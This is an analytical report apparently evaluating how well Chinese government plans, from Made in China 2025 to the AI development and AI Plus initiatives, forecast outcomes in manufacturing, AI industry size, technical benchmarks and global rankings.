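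The main US export controls came too late to explain why China missed its 2020 target. The United States imposed country-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and earlier restrictions mainly affected particular companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. The 2022 controls better explain China's slow progress since then on the most advanced chips. Even so, SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei using older machines, although the process is very inefficient.

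Official localisation ratios (the share of products bought in China that are also made there) may overstate how much buyers trust Chinese chips. Boullenois and colleagues report that some companies meet their quotas by using Chinese chips for backup or secondary functions while keeping foreign chips for critical work.

### Why the evaluators disagree

Published scores for Made in China 2025 range from 86% of targets to two sectors in ten. The highest comes from the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post (2024), which compiled more than 260 goals from official books and other sources for *Made in China 2025: China meets most targets in manufacturing plan*. Boullenois and colleagues and Blaugher and colleagues both summarise its results and Bloomberg's, which cover 13 technologies. Blaugher and colleagues also summarise a study by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China of how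 far each sector still relied on foreign suppliers. Andreas Mischer of MERICS (2025), in *Made in China 2025 – successful enough to make an industrial-policy sequel credible*, sorted the sectors into three groups.

| Evaluation | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post | More than 260 goals | 86% met |
| Blaugher and colleagues, for the US-China Commission | Ten sectors, judged on selected targets | About half broadly successful |
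| Bloomberg | 13 technologies | China leads in five, is competitive in seven and trails in one |
| The Wire China | Ten sectors | Six successes, two failures, two undecided |
| MERICS | Ten sectors | Three strong, five moderate, two limited |
| EU Chamber | Self-sufficiency in ten sectors | China leads in three, relies on foreign suppliers in seven |
| Boullenois and colleagues, of Rhodium Group | Four objectives in each sector | Strong on all four in two sectors |

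Part of the disagreement is over whether to count sectors or individual targets. Blaugher and colleagues list 40 targets and mark 14 as met (35%), 19 as missed, five as mixed and two as unclear. The same study can therefore support the claim that China succeeded in half of the sectors or that it met about a third of the targets. Aviation accounts for seven of the 19 missed targets, and it lowers the score for targets much more than the score for sectors.

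The count also depends on how sectors are divided. Aviation and space are a single sector in the plan, but Blaugher and colleagues judge them separately and count space equipment among their five successes. China landed a rover on Mars and brought back samples from the Moon on time. MERICS and The Wire China judge aerospace as one sector, and both put it at the bottom because of the airliner.

The kind of target explains more of the gap. The South China Morning Post's examples are mostly of things China can now make or do. It found that China had met most of its integrated-circuit goals because Chinese companies could produce items such as desktop processors and solid-state drives. Blaugher and colleagues judged chips by market share and marked every target as missed. A country can learn to make a product long before its companies win most of the market. The newspaper described only some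 of its 260 goals, so outsiders can't repeat its count.

Evaluators also disagree about what makes a product Chinese. Foreign firms had about 80% of China's CT scanner market in 2022, but imports met only about 40% of demand because those firms had moved production to China. China was therefore about 60% self-sufficient by place of manufacture but about 20% by ownership. The Green Book uses the first measure for some targets and the second for others, and Boullenois and colleagues found that China did better on reducing imports than on reducing its reliance on foreign companies.

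Evaluators can even reach different verdicts from the same number. The target for farm machinery was a 95% share of the home market by 2025, and the share in 2023 was about 90%. Blaugher and colleagues call this "mixed", while Boullenois and colleagues call the target "fully achieved". The share was also 90% in 2016, so neither verdict is much use to a forecaster. In this sector too, the average hides the real gap, which is in high-powered tractors. In 2019, Chinese factories made 96% of tractors of up to 100 horsepower bought in China, but only 17% of those of 200 horsepower or more.

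Most evaluators rate vehicles a clear success, but Boullenois and colleagues, who included energy-efficient petrol cars, rate them only "mixed". Foreign firms still had about 60% of that market in 2024. In medicines, Chinese firms missed the 2020 goal for approvals in Europe and the United States but met the 2025 goal of at least five, with seven drugs approved by the US regulator since 2019.

The plan's purpose is also disputed. Mischer argues that it originally aimed to keep China's economy growing until the country was rich, and that self-reliance became the main objective only after the trade war with the United States began in 2018. The plan looks less successful when judged on growth than on self-reliance. At least 20% of China's industrial companies are losing money, and the firms that tied themselves to the plan showed no measurable gain in productivity.

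None of these scores measures forecast skill, because none compares the targets with the growth expected without the plan. A better score would leave out or discount sectors such as wind turbines, high-speed rail and ships, where China was already strong in 2015. It would give more credit for vehicles, where a linear projection from 2015 would have been far too low.

### What separated the hits from the misses

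Blaugher and colleagues identify four conditions that they think explain most of the results.

China struggled in industries such as jet engines and advanced chips, where newcomers needed both huge investment and knowledge that firms build up over decades. It did well in others, such as solar panels, where large factories and local suppliers were enough to bring down the price.

China's access to foreign technology varied by industry. Foreign train makers shared their designs in return for a place in China's railway expansion, but the leading chip and aircraft companies kept their best technology at home.

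Farmers kept buying large John Deere machines despite subsidies for Chinese ones, because they trusted the brand and its repair network. No foreign incumbent was as strong in electric cars, and for much of the period the government used tariffs and subsidy rules to keep foreign-made electric cars out.

China did better in industries where firms could improve a known product on the factory floor, such as batteries and wind turbines, than in those that needed new scientific discoveries, such as new materials.

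Boullenois and colleagues find that Chinese firms gained the most world market share where an industry needed a lot of capital, had a large home market or had no established leader. This seems to contradict Blaugher and colleagues, who treat the need for capital as an obstacle for China. The chip industry helps to reconcile the two findings. The need for capital was an obstacle mainly for China's competitors, which had to earn a return on it. With state money, Chinese firms could expand quickly in older chips, where they could buy the machines and the methods were well known. State money did much less for advanced chips, where Chinese firms lacked the knowledge and tools.

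Some results don't fit the conditions. New medicines depend heavily on basic research, and the industry has powerful incumbents, yet China met its main drug targets. A 2015 reform that sped up drug approvals probably helped. In new materials, the Chinese-made share of carbon fibre rose from 12.5% in 2015 to over 60% in 2023, partly because makers of wind turbine blades needed so much of it. COMAC had a large home market of state-owned airlines but still fell behind.

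The conditions may also reflect hindsight, because researchers drew them up after they knew the results. For example, whether electric cars had strong incumbents depends on whether they count as cars or as a new product. In 2015, someone who classed them as cars would have pointed to Volkswagen and Toyota and predicted failure. The Wire China reports that China's own planners did not foresee the change.

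A forecaster in 2015 could have predicted much of how Made in China 2025 turned out. Boeing and Airbus dominated China's airliner market, foreign firms supplied all of the country's memory chips, and Chinese suppliers had earned 1.9% of worldwide chip revenue in 2013. The government had also recognised before the plan that China's basic research was weak. These facts would have been enough to predict the missed targets for airliners and advanced chips, and IC Insights did predict the miss in chips. They would have been less useful for predicting which targets would be met, since nothing in them suggested that electric car sales would pass their target four years early.

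Access to foreign technology was the hardest condition to forecast because it depended on other governments, and the plan changed what they did. The US trade report that justified the 2018 tariffs mentioned the plan 116 times. The plan was also one reason for a 2018 law that strengthened US screening of foreign investment and for the later chip controls. In Germany, the sale of Kuka made it easier for politicians to block later Chinese purchases. Addison argued in *Why the Made in China 2025 road map to hi-tech supremacy* that official targets had become harder to reach because Chinese companies could no longer acquire foreign technology as easily.

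Publishing a target can make it harder to reach if foreign governments react against it, and easier if officials spend money to meet it. Anyone forecasting the results in 2015 would have had to predict how foreign governments would react to the plan, as well as what Chinese firms could do.

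## China's AI industry and technology targets since 2017

Made in China 2025 left out AI, so testing how well China's government forecast AI requires other documents. Four central agencies issued an "Internet Plus" AI plan in May 2016 with goals for 2018. The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The industry ministry published an action plan for 2018 to 2020 in December 2017. Together, these documents set targets for the size of the AI industry, the performance of particular products and China's rank in the world.

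According to official figures, China met its targets for the size of its AI industry years early, though officials changed how they counted during that time. Most of the product targets are too vague to check. China met its ranking targets in some fields but not in large language models, which became the main field of competition after the plans came out.

### The size targets

The State Council's plan set minimum sizes for the core AI industry, meaning the firms whose revenue counts towards the target. They were 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the plan also had targets for "related industries" of 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan in the same years. The core targets imply steady growth:

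2020 to 2025: (400 / 150)^(1/5) − 1 = 21.7% a year

2025 to 2030: (1,000 / 400)^(1/5) − 1 = 20.1% a year

The 2017 plan's first target may have come from extending a goal in the 2016 plan at a constant growth rate. The 2016 plan, published in translation by CSET as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, called for an AI market at "the 100-billion level" by 2018. Growing from 100 billion to 150 billion yuan in two years takes 22% a year, almost the same rate as in the later periods.

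If so, their starting figure was far too high. The Internet Society of China put the 2018 market at 33.9 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019). The research firm IDC put it at US$1.76 billion, or about 12 billion yuan, according to Song's *China’s AI market size reaches USD 1.76 billion in 2018*.

### Five answers for 2020

In September 2020 the first target looked unachievable. A vice minister of industry said China's core AI industry had reached 51 billion yuan by the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020), so it would have had to triple in a year to meet the target.

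Four months later, the industry appeared to have reached twice the target. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, put the industry's size at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1% from 2019, according to Xinhua (2021). That growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, five times the vice minister's figure for that year.

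In its 2018 white paper on AI applications, CAICT estimated China's AI market at 23.7 billion yuan in 2017. Reaching 263 billion yuan two years later would have required elevenfold growth, so CAICT almost certainly widened its definition between the two estimates.

Other estimates for 2020 fall on both sides of the target. The Shenzhen AI Industry Association reported 325.1 billion yuan, according to Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021). The association also counted 6,425 AI companies, more than the industry ministry would count in 2025. According to China Internet Watch, Intel and the consultancy Deloitte expected the industry to grow 30% to 205.8 billion yuan in 2021, which implies about 158 billion in 2020. In 2019, the Internet Society forecast only 71 billion for 2020.

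A test of forecast skill also needs a trend from before the plan. In March 2017 the state newspaper Economic Information Daily published an AI market estimate of 23.9 billion yuan for 2016 and a forecast of 38.1 billion for 2018, as quoted in 观研报告网's *2018-2023年中国人工智能产业市场竞争现状调查与未来发展方向研究报告*, a market research brochure. Those figures imply growth of 26.3% a year, which would bring the market to 61 billion yuan in 2020 and 195 billion in 2025.

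### Three times the target in 2025

The value of China's core AI industry passed the 2025 target of 400 billion yuan by June 2022, according to the industry minister at the time, quoted in Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a later industry minister put the 2025 value at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target.

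It is uncertain which year the figure of 1.2 trillion yuan for China's core AI industry describes. An article carried by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) gives it as the expected figure for 2026, after growth of nearly 30%, which would put 2025 at about 930 billion. In December 2026 an official still gave the figure as 1.2 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), although the number of AI firms had risen from 6,200 to 6,600. Ministers seem to announce the figure as a threshold once the industry has passed it, so it is a poor measure of growth within a year.

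Part of the reported increase came from counting more things. According to Global Times, the industry ministry says the sector grew by 700% between 2019 and 2022, which fits a rise from the vice minister's figure of 51 billion yuan to about 400 billion. CAICT's count less than doubled over the same period, from about 263 billion yuan to the 508 billion that People's Daily Online's *China makes progress in AI industry* (2023) gives for 2022.

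The official definition of the core AI industry seems to have widened again in 2024. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) valued the industry at 578.4 billion yuan in 2023. CAICT then reported more than 900 billion for 2024 and growth of 24%, according to *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (Hangzhou municipal government, 2025). That growth rate implies a 2023 total of about 726 billion, so roughly 150 billion yuan of the 2024 total probably came from a broader definition. Beijing officials seem to have used a narrower one. *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (Beijing municipal government, 2025) reports that the city's nearly 350 billion yuan was half the national total, which would make that total about 700 billion.

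### What counts as core

Most of the 2024 total came from ordinary products with AI in them. TechNode (2025) gives CAICT's breakdown:

| Layer | Revenue in 2024 (billion yuan) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as chips and computing | 309.9 | 54% |
| Models and frameworks | 31.5 | 18% |
| Applications, with AI phones, computers and connected cars driving growth | 566.5 | 13% |

The 2017 plan set separate, much larger targets for "related industries", which a reader might have expected to include phones and cars. Without the application layer, the 2024 total is 341 billion yuan, still short of the 2025 target. If the other two layers grew as fast in 2025 as in 2024, they reached about 514 billion yuan that year, and China met the target roughly on time instead of years early.

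Nine years after the State Council set the targets, Chinese statisticians still had no settled definition of the AI industry. Zhu, Geng and He (2026), one of whom works at the research institute of the National Bureau of Statistics, propose one in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*. They would count every firm in certain industries, including chip manufacturing, industrial robots and digital content such as e-books, online music, films and games. In other industries, they would search firms' descriptions of their business for 110 keywords and have government departments confirm the matches. The keywords include "deep learning" and "speech recognition", but also "database", "Internet of Things" and "computer programming".

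Zhu and colleagues applied the method to one region, where revenue grew by 11.6% in 2024, about half of CAICT's national rate. Profits fell by 2.1%, and firms that provide computing power made a loss. A revenue target would not show this, since an industry can meet it while losing money.

The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also under the industry ministry, uses a much wider definition. It put the "core" sector at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, four times the minister's figure (Ma, 2026, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*). That would fall just short of the State Council's target of 5 trillion yuan for related industries.

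CCID's forecasts have changed as much as the definitions. It once expected the core industry to pass 600 billion yuan in 2026, according to Global Times. In January 2024 its consulting arm forecast 1.73 trillion yuan for 2035, as Fan (2024) reports. By April 2026 its forecast for 2035 was 29.6 trillion, 17 times as much. The ministry's own specialists have not agreed on a better number than the State Council's targets, which may look crude.

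At the other extreme, IDC counts only spending on AI products. It expected the Chinese market to pass US$26 billion (roughly 180 billion yuan) by 2026, according to I-Connect007's *IDC*. By that measure, China would not have reached half of its 2025 target.

### Scoring the size targets

A positive skill score means that the target came closer to the outcome than the earlier trend did.

| Count | Size (billion yuan) | Ratio to target | Skill |
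|---|---|---|---|
| **2020: target 150, trend 61** | | | |
| Internet Society of China (a 2019 forecast) | 71 | 0.47 | −6.8 |
| Intel and Deloitte (implied) | 158 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| CAICT | 303 | 2.02 | 0.37 |
| Shenzhen AI Industry Association | 325 | 2.17 | 0.34 |
| **2025: target 400, trend 195** | | | |
| CAICT without applications (extrapolated) | 514 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| Industry minister | 1,200 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
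| CCID | 4,770 | 11.93 | 0.04 |

The 2020 target ranges from an excellent forecast to a very bad one, depending on whose count of the outcome one uses. It does worst on the Internet Society's count, which most closely matches the 2017 market estimate behind the trend, although the exact score means little because the trend is close to the outcome. The positive scores compare a trend based on a narrow definition with an outcome based on a broad one, so the target gets credit for the change in definition.

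The choice of trend matters less. Deloitte's white paper on China's AI industry puts the market at 11.2 billion yuan in 2015 and 14.2 billion in 2016. Continuing that growth gives only 37 billion for 2020, but the result for the target has the same sign under each count.

By the end of 2020 the 2025 target was out of date. CAICT's figure for that year was already three-quarters of the 400 billion yuan target, and growth of 15.1% a year from there would have produced 612 billion by 2025. The target's skill is −0.36 when measured against that later trend and the minister's figure of 1.2 trillion. In December 2021 Shanghai set a 2025 target of 400 billion yuan for its own AI industry, the same as the State Council's target for the whole country.

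Growth rates are a fairer test than levels, because a change in definition distorts only the year in which it happens. The reported rates were 18% in 2022, 13.9% in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. The 2025 figure is an estimate from China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). The rates average about 24% a year, close to both the 22% implied by the plan and the 26% implied by the newspaper forecast of March 2017. The planners' growth rate was reasonable even though their levels were wrong, as with the first edition's chip projections in Made in China 2025. But the average depends heavily on 2025, and is 19% without it.

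### The technical targets for 2020

The industry ministry's action plan had targets that sound much easier to check. DigiChina's translation gives the wording. The most specific ones are below.

| Product | Target for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese speech recognition | 96% average accuracy across settings | Companies claimed it, without naming a test |
| Facial recognition | Over 97% of faces detected and over 90% recognised in complex moving scenes | No matching public test |
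| Chinese-English translation | Over 85% accuracy | No scale stated |
| Medical imaging | Over 95% of common diseases detected, under 1% missed, under 5% false alarms | Figures conflict |
| Data-centre AI chips | 128 TFLOPS, at more than 1 TFLOPS per watt | Speed met, efficiency missed |
| Consumer drones | Camera mount steady to 0.005 degrees | Met within weeks |

*Speech.* In December 2019 China Electronics News' *2020年全国工业和信息化工作会议 特刊* (2019), a special issue for the ministry's annual conference, reported speech recognition accuracy above 97% for Baidu, iFlytek and Sogou, but did not name the test. Accuracy depends heavily on the recordings, and a system that gets 97% of characters right in a quiet room may do far worse on a noisy street. The same three companies had announced 97% in November 2016, a year before the ministry set its target of 96%. If the companies' figures are right, they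 had already passed the target when the ministry set it. If the figures are too high, it is unclear whether China met the target.

Chinese companies did very well in the best public tests of face recognition, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. In its 2018 evaluation, the best programs failed in about 0.2% of searches through millions of photographs, and the Chinese company Yitu was among the leaders. But the photographs were mostly clear portraits of people facing the camera, and the ministry's target was for crowds in motion. The result makes it likely that Chinese firms were near or past 90%, but it can't confirm it.

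*Translation.* Researchers have no agreed way to express translation accuracy as a percentage. They usually measure overlap with a human translation or ask people to rate the result. Microsoft announced in March 2018 that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese-English news. Raters gave both the machine and the humans about 69 out of 100. Even professionals would have missed the ministry's 85% target on that scale, so the ministry must have had some other measure in mind.

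The medical imaging target includes both 95% detection and a miss rate below 1%. The first figure is redundant, because a system that misses fewer than 1% of cases detects more than 99% of them. The drafters may have used "detect" to mean the range of diseases covered, or the translation may have blurred a distinction. The target also covers diseases of the brain, lungs, eyes, bones, heart and breasts, and no public test covers all of them.

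Huawei announced its Ascend 910 chip in August 2019. It could perform 256 trillion 16-bit calculations a second (TFLOPS), twice the ministry's target, at a maximum power of 310 watts. That is 0.83 TFLOPS per watt, short of the target of 1. Nvidia's A100, the leading American chip of 2020, also fell short, with 312 TFLOPS at 400 watts, or 0.78 per watt. Nvidia's H100 reached about 1.4 in 2022.

China met the speed target with the Ascend 910, a chip it could not then manufacture at home. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the chip, and American rules stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in September 2020.

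DJI advertised a camera mount with a precision of 0.005 degrees on its Mavic Air, a consumer drone released in January 2018, the month after the action plan. The drone would already have been in development when the ministry set the target.

The ministry also set a target for self-driving cars in 2018, when it invited companies to compete for government support in 16 areas of AI under a plan translated in CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*. By 2020, cars were to drive themselves under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. The ministry approved the first two such models for public roads in December 2025. The target concerned the technology, which companies had already shown in prototypes, so the five-year delay shows how far a working prototype can be from a product.

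The measurable targets tended to be ones that companies had already met or were about to meet, so meeting them is weak evidence of foresight. The exception is chip efficiency, where the ministry set a target beyond the world's best product and China missed it.

### The rank targets

The agencies behind the 2016 plan wanted China's AI to reach "international parity" by 2018. China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) described the goal as being "in line with" the rest of the world. Fourteen months later, the State Council set nearly the same goal for 2020, to be "in step" with globally advanced levels. So the planners seem to have stopped expecting parity by 2018 well before the deadline.

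Whether China was in step in 2020 depends on the field. Tsinghua University's *人工智能发展报告 2020* (2020) compared countries by their research output over the previous decade. China came just behind the United States in more than ten areas, including machine learning, chips and language processing. It had published more papers than the United States in multimedia and the Internet of Things, but still had to catch up in five areas, including robotics and the theory of computation. By this measure, China was nearly in step. But papers are a poor guide to who has the strongest systems. In May 2020, the American company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Huawei announced a Chinese model of similar size, PanGu-α, about eleven months later.

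China's 2017 AI plan set a goal for "some technologies and applications" to lead the world by 2025. The same plan states that China was already "leading the world in voice recognition and visual recognition technologies", so by the planners' own account they had met the goal when they wrote it. The target therefore has no forecast skill, since a forecast of no change would have done just as well.

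Eric Schmidt's stronger prediction, that China would be "better than us" by 2025, did not come true in large language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in January 2026 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Another measure makes the gap look smaller. On the Arena leaderboard, users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* for 2025 put the best American model 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and only 1.7% ahead in February 2025. Its 2026 edition put the lead at 2.7% in March 2026. Scores on the leaderboard were about 1,500 by then, so 2.7% is about 40 points. The leaderboard's formula for the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote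 is

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

which gives about 56% for a difference of 40. A typical user would hardly notice such a gap.

The measures are compatible, since users who ask everyday questions may not be able to tell two strong models apart. The difference is larger on harder tasks. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. The centre is part of a rival government, but its finding is consistent with Epoch's.

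None of this settles whether China will become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Chinese institutions tend to cite patents and downloads as evidence that it will. According to the article carried by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, China has 60% of the world's AI patents, and its open models, which anyone can download and run, have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. The patent share measures how much Chinese institutions file, not how useful the inventions are. Downloads are better evidence because developers choose which model to use, although automated systems also download the same model many times. Epoch's estimate of the gap is a more useful baseline for forecasting. If Chinese models are still about seven months behind in 2030, China will have missed its goal in this field, regardless of how many patents it holds.

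### Large language models

China's planners did not foresee that large language models would become the centre of the field. The action plan called for AI chips to support "mainstream" types of neural network, such as convolutional, recurrent and long short-term memory networks. Its examples did not include the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google had published six months earlier. The omission is understandable, since in 2017 few people outside the field expected the transformer to displace the others.

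In 2020 the state's flagship research programme issued a call for project proposals, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, which followed the 2017 plan's five directions: big data, cross-media, swarm, hybrid and autonomous intelligence. The first topic was a neural network inspired by the structure of the brain, with at least a million neurons. Officials wanted it to need far less labelled data than existing networks. The second topic was spiking networks, which imitate the way nerve cells fire. OpenAI, by contrast, was getting its results at the time by making a conventional design much larger and training it on far more text.

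Parts of the 2017 plan came close to describing what language models later did. It called for breakthroughs in unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and for models "with natural language understanding at the core". But these were two items in a long list of aims, and a reader in 2017 would have had no reason to pick them out.

### Chip controls

The 2017 plan listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses but did not make its target dates of 2025 and 2030 conditional on foreign supply. By October 2019 the US government had put several of China's leading AI companies on a trade blacklist, and in 2022 it imposed country-wide chip controls.

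It is hard to say how much the American chip controls slowed China. Wang Yiming, a former deputy director of a State Council research centre, argues in Ma's article that American containment has spurred Chinese breakthroughs. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, offers some support for his view. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of Nvidia's leading chip made with slower connections to comply with the first controls. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around those connections, and they trained a strong model on a modest number of chips.

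But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. A shortage can lead engineers to use chips more efficiently and still leave them with a weaker model than they would have built with more chips. The controls may have contributed to the seven-month gap, but China might have been behind without them, since PanGu-α, released before the controls began in 2022, trailed GPT-3 by even longer.

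### DeepSeek and the national champions

The government also picked companies to lead particular fields. In November 2017 the science ministry assigned four firms to build platforms that others could use. Baidu was assigned self-driving cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. The ministry added SenseTime for computer vision in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019, bringing the number of these "national champions" to 15.

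DeepSeek could not have been among the champions because Liang founded it only in 2023, with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and coding. Investors were alarmed by how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to have trained its models, and Nvidia lost almost US$600 billion in market value in one day. Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, three other Chinese developers of well-known language models, were not champions either.

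The list was partly right as a forecast. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most widely used open models in the world, and Baidu was the first large Chinese company to release a rival to ChatGPT. But Alibaba succeeded in a field other than the one the ministry had assigned it. The ministry picked firms that were already large or well known. Size and reputation are a fair guide to which firms will still matter in a few years, but a much weaker guide to which will lead in a new technology, because some of the eventual leaders did not yet exist.

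Six of the 15 champions, including Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek, were on the US blacklist by October 2019. The US government cited surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang for most of them and national security for Huawei, not their place on the ministry's list. But the Chinese government had favoured companies with large security businesses, which were the most exposed to sanctions.

### Did the state still help?

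Defenders of the plans can reply that a government can pay for universities, train researchers, build computing centres and let companies find the uses, without having to predict which company or technology will succeed.

The evidence on people is the most favourable. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had written DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Researchers at Tsinghua, a state university, founded Zhipu in 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supported by the science ministry and the city of Beijing, announced the language model Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021, before most Chinese companies took the field seriously. Some of the model's developers later started companies. China's patent office, CNIPA, found that universities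 and research institutes were strong in patents for basic algorithms and hardware, while companies filed more for specific applications.

It is less clear that the AI plans produced China's many capable AI researchers. Tsinghua and the other leading universities were strong long before 2017. CNIPA dates the rapid growth in AI patents from 2014, with a rise of 96% in 2015, two years before the State Council's plan. The education ministry approved the first 35 undergraduate AI degrees in 2019, so their first full intake graduated in 2023, the year Liang founded DeepSeek. Those graduates may have helped since then, but they can't explain why China already had so many capable researchers by then.

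State computing centres did little for DeepSeek's early work. High-Flyer had built its own cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by 2021, before the American controls. Other companies may have benefited more from public computing, but many of the centres later stood idle, which suggests that many companies did not.

Comparing fields gives a rough idea of how much the plan's priorities mattered. Planners prioritized speech and facial recognition, where China was already strong, and it stayed strong. They largely overlooked large language models, yet China became the clear second country in them, months behind the United States. General strengths such as researchers, a big home market and rich private companies explain both results better than the plan's priorities do. A forecaster in 2017 who ignored the plan and extrapolated from those strengths would have expected China to be a close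 second in whatever form of AI came next.

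## Targets for putting AI to use in China

In August 2025 the State Council added a new kind of target, for how widely people and firms use AI. It did not say how to measure use, and published figures for 2026 range from about 11% to 98%, depending on what they count. Targets for driverless cars are easier to check, because they name levels of automation and carmakers need permits to sell such cars.

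### The AI Plus targets

The State Council's AI Plus directive, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025, translated by CSET), has six target areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It calls for the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also sets a goal for China to have a "smart society" by 2035.

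A penetration rate is the share of some group that uses a technology, but the State Council didn't say which group its targets cover. ChinaTalk reads the target as 70% of the country. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment reads the 2030 figure as 90% of "wide swaths" of the economy. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with a legal or policy background, whether the rates apply to the six areas or to the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most added that the text isn't clear. Applying the rates to the six areas would be odd, because one of them is global cooperation, where nobody can measure the penetration of AI agents.

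It is also unclear which applications count toward the target. In the Chinese text, the list of devices and agents ends with *deng*, roughly "and so on", so officials can add others. For devices, the rate could be a share of sales or a share of those in use. In a hypothetical country, people replace a quarter of their phones each year, and AI phones make up 40%, 60% and then 80% of sales. After three years, 80% of new phones have AI, but only 45% of phones in use do. The country would meet a 70% target for sales but not for phones in use.

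Official English versions can make the 70% figure sound like a projection. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) calls it "expected", a word with no equivalent in the Chinese text.

Local governments have copied the target without defining it. In December 2025, the AI Plus plan of Chongqing, a large city in the south-west, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), set targets of 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027. Like many local growth targets, these are more ambitious than Beijing's. The city's five-year plan for AI, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (重庆市人民政府, 2026), repeats the national target of 90% by 2030. Chongqing's first deadline falls a year before the national one, so its officials may be the first who have to decide how to measure progress.

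### The five-year plan and the sector plans

China's legislature adopted the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan in March 2026. According to The Strategist's *China’s plan to scale its way to AI dominance*, the plan promises to "deepen and expand" AI Plus, develop better AI chips, build more computing hubs and make computing cheaper for small firms. These priorities have no amounts attached. In the same month, the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said he expected AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council set the same figure for "related industries" in 2017, so he may have been repeating an old target instead of making a new forecast.

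Plans for single sectors set goals that are easier to count. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) summarises the industry ministry's software plan, which aims to extend AI coding tools and development platforms to more than 20,000 major software firms by 2028. The plan also calls for 100 benchmark applications built on agents and at least five high-quality open-source projects.

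The first of these goals is probably easy to meet. China had about 38,000 software firms above the official size threshold in 2023, so if "major" refers to that threshold, the ministry is aiming for roughly half of them. Programmers were among the first workers to use generative AI heavily, and most of these firms might adopt the tools by 2028 even without a plan.

A similar plan for factories appeared in January 2026. CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, notes that the plan's appendices are unusually detailed for a national AI policy. The Chinese original's goals for 2027 include 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical uses of AI to promote and 1,000 benchmark firms.

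Officials can largely control these numbers, because they decide which datasets are high-quality and which firms are benchmarks. People's Daily's *人工智能赋能千行百业* (2026) reports that 20 industries already have more than 1,000 uses of AI between them, and that by August 2026 China had more than 126,000 "high-quality datasets" across all fields. The ministry may count differently, but these figures suggest that reaching the targets of 500 or 100 would be weak evidence of how much factories use AI.

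### What the 80% figure counts

On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported planning agency data showing that the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries had passed 80%. This rate measures something different from the AI Plus targets, so it does not show that China reached the 2027 goal a year early.

The target is for smart devices and agents, while the agency's figure is for AI in general, which could include a ten-year-old camera system that spots faulty parts. The agency also counts only "key industries", which Xinhua doesn't list. They may be the 20 that People's Daily mentions, including steel, cars and medicines. The two also use different Chinese terms, though translators often use "penetration rate" for both. The State Council's *pujilü* suggests how common something is among users, while the agency's *shentoulü* literally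 means a rate of permeation.

It is also unclear whether the 80% is a share of firms, factories, tasks or industries. If 20 key industries had 500 firms each, and one firm in each of 16 industries used AI, penetration would be 80% by industry but 0.16% by firm.

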